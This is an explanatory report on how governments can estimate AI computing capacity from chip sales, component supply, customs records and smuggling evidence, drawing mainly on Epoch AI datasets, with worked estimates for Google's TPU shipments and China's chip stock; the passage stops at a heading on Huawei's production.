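# What governments can learn about AI from data on computing power

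## What compute data are and what a government would ask of them

Compute means both the computing capacity that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) and the number of operations that a task requires. Compute data are counts and estimates of either, such as how many AI chips a company has sold, how big a new data centre is, or how many operations went into training a particular model. Governments want these data because they usually learn of a new AI model only when its developer announces it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described this as the US government's normal position until late 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gave much the same account, but added that companies sometimes chose to notify the government beforehand.

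Some governments now know more about AI models before their release. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, so US officials knew of the model beforehand. In August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, though according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* it has not published the text. However, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests new models, would not get access to the latest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

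Early sight of this kind rests on the developer's consent, and a developer in a rival country has little reason to give it. Models that a company uses only in-house are harder still to see: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that deployments are most visible once outside users have access. A government can collect a good deal of compute data without asking the developer for anything. It might put four questions to them:

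- Who can build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability then existing? A regulator needs to know which companies to talk to, and an intelligence service wants to know whether a rival state has one.
- Where is the capacity? The location of the machines affects which government can inspect them, and which could switch them off.
- How fast is it growing? Anyone planning electricity supply or export policy needs a rate as well as a total.
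- Is a jump in capability near? Warning of one would give a government time to prepare, for instance by strengthening its computer networks before attackers get hold of the model.

Better counts of chips will give governments better answers about who has computing power, where it is and how fast it is growing. Whether a jump in AI capability is near depends on what software will be able to do, which chip counts cannot settle unless capability follows compute.

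### From chip factory to model

Most of the public datasets on this subject come from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that estimates chip sales, chip ownership, data centre construction and the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists mainly philanthropic gifts, the largest of which was $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office and the UK government.

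Making a cutting-edge AI chip starts with its design, which takes a year or longer according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designer, such as Nvidia, then sends its files to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all such chips. TSMC etches the circuits onto silicon wafers and packages the finished pieces together with fast memory from other suppliers. Epoch AI estimates the quantities of wafers, packaging and memory used largely by working backwards from chip sales. It assumes that the wafers go into a chip 12 weeks before its sale, and the packaging and memory 8 weeks before. Because the estimates rely on sales data, they can't give a government advance notice of those sales. To get those extra weeks of warning, a government would need production data from the factories.

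The next stage is the sale. Chip vendors book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and Epoch AI mostly counts chips at that point. Assembly and installation then take weeks or months.

The building that will house the chips has usually been under way for much longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. For Meta's Hyperion site, for example, Epoch AI has an entry from December 2024 with no computing capacity, and a forecast for January 2028 of capacity equal to 3.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would be nearly five times the capacity of the largest site it recorded in operation in May 2026. Forecast dates can slip, but a project of that size is visible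 for years before it reaches full capacity.

The companies that use the machines often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies, chiefly the hyperscalers. These are the few very large cloud companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that own most AI chips. A table of owners therefore gives little idea of what either developer can do. To produce a model, the user carries out a training run, which for the most capable systems takes months and, as Belfield writes, a large fraction of the company's computing power.

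The table below converts this into rough lead times. A lead time is the time from when an observer could see a sign of a capability to when the capability appears. The table assumes three months from sale to operation and another three for training. It leaves out any testing between the end of training and release.

| Link in the chain | What observers collect | Shortest time before the model appears |
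|---|---|---|
| Wafers, packaging and memory | Supply-chain estimates | 8 to 9 months |
| Chip sale | Company accounts, customs records | 6 months |
| Data centre | Satellite images, building permits | 15 months to almost 4 years, from the start of construction |
| User | Financial filings, power capacity that developers disclose | 3 months |
| Training run | Developers' reports, outside estimates | 3 months if the developer reports it, otherwise none |
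| Model | Test results | None |

These are minimums that assume a developer puts new chips straight into a training run, which many do not. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it, so a model may use few of the most recently delivered chips.

Publication delay also shortens the warning a government gets. Epoch AI's first estimates of how much capacity each leading developer was using at the end of 2025 appeared the following September, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer could have trained and released a model in the meantime.

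Relying on one publisher for so much of this data is risky. Epoch AI bases its estimates of chip ownership and component use on its own estimate of chip sales. An error in the sales estimate would carry into all three datasets, so their agreement with one another would be little evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It does compare its component figures with those of several outside analysts, and anyone can download the data. A government about to take an expensive step based on these figures would want to check at least the sales total against its own tax and customs records.

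### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as 1.5 × 2.3. The size of a training run is measured as the total number of FLOP it uses. Belfield gives about 2 × 10²¹ for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as many. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day of continuous use, so 10,000 of them would need a little over three weeks for a run of GPT-4's size. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so training takes longer in practice.

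Chips differ too much for a plain count to mean anything, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip of 2022:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to numbers stored in eight binary digits, a coarse format that is precise enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only arithmetic, but running a model for users also depends on memory and on how fast chips pass data to one another, so two countries with the same number of H100e could differ a good deal in how many users they can serve. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew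 2.6 times.

The stock is all the chips in existence at a date, and the flow is what the industry adds in a period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to install. The other 4 million are the final quarter's flow. According to Epoch AI, the quarterly flow has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. If growth holds steady at 2.5 times a year, chips sold in the past twelve months make up three fifths of the stock, and a government inventory that is a year old omits them.

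Developers use this capacity for training, inference and experiments. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, such as the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to translate a letter. Experiments use the rest. For example, a team might train a small model to test whether a new method works before using it in a large run.

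The split matters because outsiders mostly see the total. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments. If that was still so in 2025, final training runs got less than a quarter of the fleet, or under 440,000 H100e. The uses also need very different amounts of compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run a copy. Compute data are therefore much better for identifying a developer than for finding someone who has stolen a finished model.

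### Why watch chips at all

The standard argument comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, but only compute is bulky and physical. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody has a good measure of talent. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, sits in a building the size of several football fields and needs planning permission. Chips also have published specifications, so an observer who knows how many there are can work out their total computing power.

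The paper adds that very few firms make them. When it appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data centre chips, TSMC fabricated the large majority of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology: each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. (Sastry and colleagues also stress that a chip's owner can shut a user out, but that matters to a government that wants control, less to one that wants information.)

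Part of this is now out of date. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and about two thirds of computing capacity. Google, which mostly keeps its chips for its own data centres, was second. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, has its own manufacturing chain and made roughly 6% of that year's chips. An observer could once learn most of what there was to know from Nvidia's accounts, but now has to follow several companies. The factories are as much of a bottleneck as before, and Barnett, writing in August 2026, still judged new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold.

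Sastry and colleagues suggested that governments use public information on compute to estimate which companies and states could build advanced AI, now and in coming years. They said these estimates would be too coarse to suffice on their own, which is one reason they also discussed legal reporting duties. A state could hide a data centre underground. Most large data centres hold ordinary servers rather than AI chips, and even correctly identifying an AI data centre does not reveal which models are inside.

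All of this assumes that more compute means more capability. Belfield calls this the key assumption of his paper and names what would undermine it, including a failure of the trend itself, large improvements in algorithms, and methods for spreading one training run across many small sites. The assumption requires both that more chips lead to larger training runs and that larger training runs produce better models. The first is already doubtful for any single company, because a share of its compute goes to inference and experiments.

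Sastry and colleagues base their claim about training runs on scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's error at predicting the next word falls smoothly as training compute rises, with each tenfold increase cutting it by about the same proportion. Governments, however, care about whether a model can, say, break into a power company's network, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that performance on particular tasks can improve suddenly. Some researchers attribute the suddenness to scoring, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers will show a leap when the underlying skill grew gradually. Others reply that in real use a nearly correct answer is often worthless. This reply seems stronger for a government hoping for advance warning, because an attack that almost works does no damage, but an attack by the next model might.

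The other difficulty is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the training compute of notable models had been doubling about every six months, or roughly quadrupling each year. If the low estimate is right, growth in compute contributed more than algorithmic progress did, and a count of chips captures most of the overall progress, but at the high estimate it captures rather little.

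## Counting AI chips from company accounts

Chip companies publish their revenue every quarter but seldom say how many AI chips they sold. Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset therefore works backwards from money to chips. It covers five designers: Nvidia from 2022, Google from late 2022, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain the method, which for most chips comes down to one division:

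chips sold = (AI chip revenue × the model's share of that revenue) ÷ the model's average price

Companies keep many of these inputs secret, so Epoch AI gives each one a range. A program draws many random combinations of values from the ranges, and Epoch AI publishes the median result with the interval that holds the middle 90% of results. Epoch AI then converts the number of chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). It also multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated power to estimate electricity demand, and by each chip's price to estimate cost.

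Nvidia discloses the most. It reported $111.0 billion of "compute" revenue, separate from networking equipment, for the nine months to October 2025. You et al. subtract 1 to 5% for software and cloud services. They split the rest between chip models using statements by Nvidia's executives to investors, such as one that the new Blackwell generation had brought in nearly 70% of a quarter's compute revenue. Prices come from analysts and the press, and range from $25,000 to $32,000 for H100s and the similar H200s sold in 2024.

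Epoch AI's model can also be checked directly against company figures. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper match is weaker evidence because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit. After fixing a coding error in January 2026, Epoch AI found that the model produced more Hoppers than Huang had disclosed, so it raised its price assumptions. The Blackwell figure, about 15% too low, is a fairer test. Using Huang's numbers for both generations would add roughly 0.9 million H100e to Epoch AI's estimate, around 5% of the world total at the time.

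The other designers disclose less. AMD reports AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure, so Epoch AI estimates the split, starting from AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, so it relies on outside estimates. For 2025, these range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), and Epoch AI favors the higher one.

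### Google's chips in one quarter

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, a US chip company, turns the designs into finished products, orders them from TSMC and sells them, so the sales appear in Broadcom's accounts. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e.

The table below is an approximate reconstruction of that figure. The revenue comes from Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. The networking and TPU shares are the ones Epoch AI used for Broadcom's second fiscal quarter of 2026. The price is the median for the TPUv7 from You and colleagues.

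| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI revenue, July to September | ⅓ × $16.7 billion + ⅔ × $21.7 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Remove networking equipment | 40% of AI revenue | $12.0 billion |
| Keep only TPUs | 85% of custom chips | $10.2 billion |
| Divide by price | $12,000 a chip | 850,000 chips |
| Convert to H100e | 2.33 per chip | 2.0 million H100e |
| Multiply by rated power | 960 watts a chip | 0.8 gigawatts |

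The first row combines two figures because Broadcom's fiscal quarters end about a month into the calendar quarter. July fell in a fiscal quarter with $16.7 billion of AI revenue, and August and September fell in the next one, for which Broadcom had forecast $21.7 billion.

Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so You and colleagues estimate it from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. They estimate that a TPUv7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, then add Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $4,800 to make sells for $12,000.

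The result is close to Epoch AI's, but other plausible assumptions would change it. At the low end of the TPUv7's price range, $9,800, the count is 1.04 million chips, and at the high end, $14,700, it is 690,000. If networking took a third of the revenue instead of 40%, the count would be about 950,000. The 85% share may also be too high by now. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive as saying that shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were growing too. With a 75% share, the count falls to 750,000.

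For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimated 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. A proportionally wide interval around 800,000 would run from about 470,000 to 1.1 million. Although a government could not learn the number of chips to within 100,000 from these estimates, it could learn that Google's supply was growing very fast, since shipments rose by about 65% in one quarter and their computing power doubled.

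### The total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Those chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City, and the data centres housing them need roughly double that. The data for Nvidia and Google ended around the end of October 2025, which is partly why Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of that year is higher, at about 20 million.

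If quarterly additions have grown 2.5-fold a year since late 2025, when they were 4 million H100-equivalents, the total reached a little under 40 million by the end of September 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, and it would be lower if the changeover to Nvidia's next chips was slow.

Epoch AI gives a separate uncertainty interval for each chip model in each quarter. For Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the largest entry in the January data, it estimated 1.37 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million. Adding up the low ends of all the intervals would give too low a bound for the total, because some errors cancel out. But an error in the price of a dominant chip affects the estimates for every quarter in which Nvidia sold it.

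In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total capacity was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or doubling every seven months. The rate of 2.5 used above comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026). If capacity grows by a factor of g each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, so 3.3 gives 7.0 months and 2.5 gives 9.1.

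It is tempting to explain the gap by saying that January's figure describes the stock and October's the flow. The headlines do read that way, but Epoch AI fitted the January trend to quarterly sales, so both rates describe the flow. They differ mainly because of the years they cover. January's trend starts in 2022 and takes in the much faster growth of 2023, while October's starts in 2024. The slowdown is visible in the January data:

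| Third quarter of | All tracked designers, H100e | Growth in a year | Nvidia only, H100e | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | | 74,000 | |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3× | 343,000 | 4.6× |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5× | 832,000 | 2.4× |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9× | 2.37 million | 2.9× |

The table has separate Nvidia columns because the dataset includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, which makes earlier quarters look too small and growth look too fast. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. But they account for about 25% of the H100e sold that quarter in Epoch AI's own table, so the growth figure of 3.3 is probably somewhat high.

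The stock of AI chips grew faster than annual installations in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, while installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Tripling to 20 million H100e means that the stock began the year at just under 7 million and grew by about 13 million. If installations in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, about 33 million, the stock will end the year at 53 million, or 2.6 times its starting size, and its growth rate will be closer to that of installations.

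An electricity planner who still used January's rate of 3.3 times a year would expect far too much demand, because over two years that rate compounds to a factor of 11, while 2.5 times a year compounds to a factor of 6. Both rates are more reliable than the totals, because a price estimate that is always 20% too high makes every quarter's count too low by the same proportion and leaves growth unchanged. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

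### Evidence from wafers, packaging and memory

Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset estimates how much of the world's supply of advanced silicon wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The *AI chip components documentation* lists checking estimates of chip sales as one of the dataset's uses.

The check compares demand, which Epoch AI derives from its chip counts, with supply, which it estimates from TSMC's revenue, analysts' reports of packaging capacity and the memory makers' disclosures. If the sales estimates were far too high, the four designers would appear to have used more packaging than TSMC had.

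The sales estimates imply that chip designers used 98% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, a period when TSMC's chief executive was describing packaging as sold out. That is a good match, although analysts' figures for capacity at the end of 2024 range from 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month. The test is looser for later quarters, when the implied use is about 84% of capacity, because the sales estimates could be nearly a fifth too low and still fit within capacity.

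Another check supports Epoch AI's method of estimating production costs. When US export rules blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimate of what an H20 costs to make gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range others had reported.

Component data can also point to chips that sales figures leave out. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Making them had used up memory and packaging, and Nvidia could have shipped them as soon as it had buyers and export licences.

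Epoch AI assumes that chips are sold 8 weeks after packaging (range 6 to 10) and 10 weeks after the silicon is finished (range 8 to 14), slightly less than the 12 given earlier. If installation takes another three months, a government with up-to-date figures from the packaging plants would see new capacity about five months before anyone could use it. With prompt sales data, it would see the capacity about three months ahead. The public doesn't get this advance notice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) appeared in May with estimates that ended in December 2025, and most of those chips were probably running by the time it was published.

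Silicon is the least useful of the three indicators. AI chips take only about a tenth of TSMC's most advanced output, so phone and computer chips can hide a large change in AI chip production. Packaging and memory go almost entirely to AI, and plans to expand them also give an earlier, though less precise, warning. Analysts expected packaging capacity to rise from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 a year later, which makes the 2026 average roughly 1.6 times that of 2025. For the flow of computing power to grow 2.5-fold, each wafer would also have to yield about 1.6 times as much computing power. Memory may limit growth even more than packaging, since all three suppliers have effectively sold out and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

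### Sources of error

Chip prices are secret, which makes nearly every estimate less certain. Analysts' price estimates for the TPUv7 ranged from $8,000 to $13,000, and Epoch AI notes that the top of most of its intervals is about twice the bottom. Uncertainty about the product mix can matter even more. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its view of which TPU models Broadcom had been making and how much profit Broadcom took. Its estimate of the number of chips rose by 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%, because more of them were newer models.

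In-house chips are even harder to count, as Amazon's Trainium2 shows. You et al. first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. They reasoned that two campuses built for Anthropic, with 1.3 million chips between them, held about half of the total. In March 2026 Epoch AI switched to figures that Amazon had disclosed and cut the estimate to 1.4 million, far below the original range. The error was about 0.7 million H100e, which hardly changes the world total but would badly mislead anyone trying to assess Amazon's computing power.

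The dataset also leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping a chip designed for OpenAI, so the number left out could grow.

Because sales are growing so fast, the estimate of how many chips are running depends heavily on the assumed delay between sale and installation. The figure of 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 assumes a delay of one quarter. With a delay of two quarters, it would be about 12 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a delay of "several" months, which could mean one quarter or two.

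Retired chips matter much less. Epoch AI does not subtract them, but the chips it recorded for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%.

Even a perfect count in H100e would be a poor measure of how much AI the chips can run, because it ignores memory and communication between chips. The H200 counts as one H100e, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Nvidia's B200 and B300 both count as about 2.5, although the B300 has 50% more memory. Epoch AI considers the unit most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

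In November, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. The 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity to run AI agents mentioned earlier is based on this index, and means that capacity doubles every five and a half months. An official who relied on the 8-bit count would have put that growth at little more than half its real size. Even so, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

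## Estimating each country's stock of AI chips

Vendors' accounts give a reasonable world total, but they don't reliably show where chips end up, because the immediate buyer is often a server maker. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports dataset, first published in October 2026, uses customs records and estimates of domestic production instead. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

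The method relies on a peculiarity of the industry. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so almost every chip has to cross a border before anyone elsewhere can use it, and customs officials record the crossing. In principle, the sum for each country is simple:

chips added = imports − re-exports + chips made and kept at home

The last term matters mostly for China, whose own chips need never cross a border.

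The American share of compute is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the US acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share of the number of chips at 18%, much higher than its share of compute. The two shares imply that the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Chinese buyers depend on weaker chips partly because US export controls have barred the sale of the most powerful ones since October 2022.

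### Why customs codes are a poor fit

Customs officials sort goods by numbered codes, and no international code exists for AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) instead uses one code for processors and controllers, which covered $304 billion of world imports in 2023, and another for servers and related machines, which covered $35 billion. The World Trade Atlas warns that codes this broad cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

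The US classifies imports with more detailed, ten-digit codes. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, used a language model to match these codes to the products that go into building and running AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Their import value had grown 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports. This is strong evidence of a construction boom, but the figures don't measure the number of chips.

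Customs records also give values in dollars, which are hard to convert into computing power. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, put US imports of "computer processing units" at $143.2 billion for the first half of 2026. A billion dollars buys 25,000 of Nvidia's B300s at about $40,000 each, or roughly 62,000 H100e. The same amount buys 83,000 of Google's TPUv7s at the $12,000 each estimated earlier, or 194,000 H100e. An analyst who doesn't know which chips were imported could therefore misjudge their computing power by a factor of three.

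Re-exports cause a different error. Suppose a thousand chips go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico, and the finished servers go on to Texas. World import figures then include the same chips twice, and an estimate based only on the first shipment wrongly adds them to Mexico's stock. Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in AI-related products, so this affects a large share of the trade. Hong Kong causes a similar problem because it is a separate customs territory, and its trade with mainland China counts as foreign trade.

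Raw trade figures can be misleading. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) opens with the example of South Korea, which is one of the world's most important chipmakers but imports more semiconductors from the US than it exports there. Trade data record goods in the form in which they cross each border, so a Korean chip inside a server from a third country enters the US as part of a server.

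### Adding up China's chips

China's stock is particularly hard to estimate because some of its chips are made domestically and others are smuggled in. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart computing capacity by country, and labelled the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned expansion for lack of information.

The most detailed public estimate of China's total stock is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up chips from each source, and the table below compares its results with Epoch AI's, in H100e. Epoch AI's figure for legal imports and domestic production is inferred from its remark that 300,000 H100e would be a quarter of the two combined.

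| Source of compute | ChinaTalk, median | ChinaTalk, range | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.2 million, with domestic production |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | (included above) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 660,000 |
| Total inside China | 1.8 million | | 1.9 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Not counted |
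| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The two totals differ mostly because ChinaTalk's includes machines that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Without those machines, the totals are almost the same.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia's sales and Huawei's output from Epoch AI. A second ChinaTalk estimate, by Nick Corvino, is a better check. He calculated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared their estimates only after finishing them. A reader then pointed them to a speech in which a Chinese government official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That would be 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if the figure was for 8-bit.

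ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval for the total, but its ends are close to the sums of all the low ends and all the high ends of the individual estimates. The true figure would fall outside such a range much less than 10% of the time, unless the errors all went in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% interval of 2.2 to 4 million.

At the end of 2025, all of China contained about as much AI compute as OpenAI alone was using. China's chips are also spread across many owners.

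This comparison somewhat understates China's capacity to run models for users. About 1.5 million of its legally imported chips are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US rules by cutting arithmetic performance while leaving plenty of memory bandwidth. They count as only 224,000 H100e, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for inference, according to ChinaTalk.

### How many chips were smuggled

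Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Smugglers have to divert chips from a legitimate supply chain and then resell them in China. Epoch AI therefore made two estimates of the quantity smuggled, one from evidence of diversion and one from evidence of resale.

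The diversion estimate starts with allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine tenths of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as possibly diverted, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

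Epoch AI reduces the alleged quantities to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 25% of diversion is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nearly all of the width of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the model in effect counts a little under half of the alleged compute as having reached China. If that 130,000 were 80% of the true total, the total would be around 165,000, and if it were 10%, the total would be 1.3 million. Epoch AI bases its central detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%), but nobody knows whether chip smuggling resembles either.

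The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Journalists found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150 that year and 20 to 200 in 2025. It estimates that most sell between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, then adds a little for buyers who don't use dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

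Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging random draws from each, which produces a narrower interval than either has alone. The narrower interval would be justified if the models' errors were independent, but the two kinds of evidence partly cover the same chips, and the journalists who missed dealers may have missed diversions too. A cautious official might prefer the full span of the two intervals, 180,000 to 2.3 million.

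Other estimates are similar, though not fully independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on it. For the two years combined, Epoch AI's chip count is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its compute figure is 47% higher because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells.

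A single court case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

Counting only documented chips gives a far smaller number. C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments of restricted chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. At the same price per chip, the shipments would contain around 440 chips, which would bring the total to roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and considers its totals almost certainly too low. They are good proof that the trade exists but are little help in estimating its size.

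Customs data offer another way to estimate these stocks, because the exporting and importing countries should record the same trade, and a gap between their figures can indicate smuggling. Juniewicz compared these records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. China's figure may be larger because selling these chips is legal there, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than exporters have to hide them elsewhere.

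At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. The gap can't simply be added to the other evidence, because both may include some of the same chips. It also isn't necessarily smuggling. Countries' trade records often differ when goods pass through a third place, because importers tend to record where goods originally came from and exporters where they are going next.

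All of these estimates stop at the end of 2025, but the trade may have continued after that. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro.

### How many chips Huawei can make

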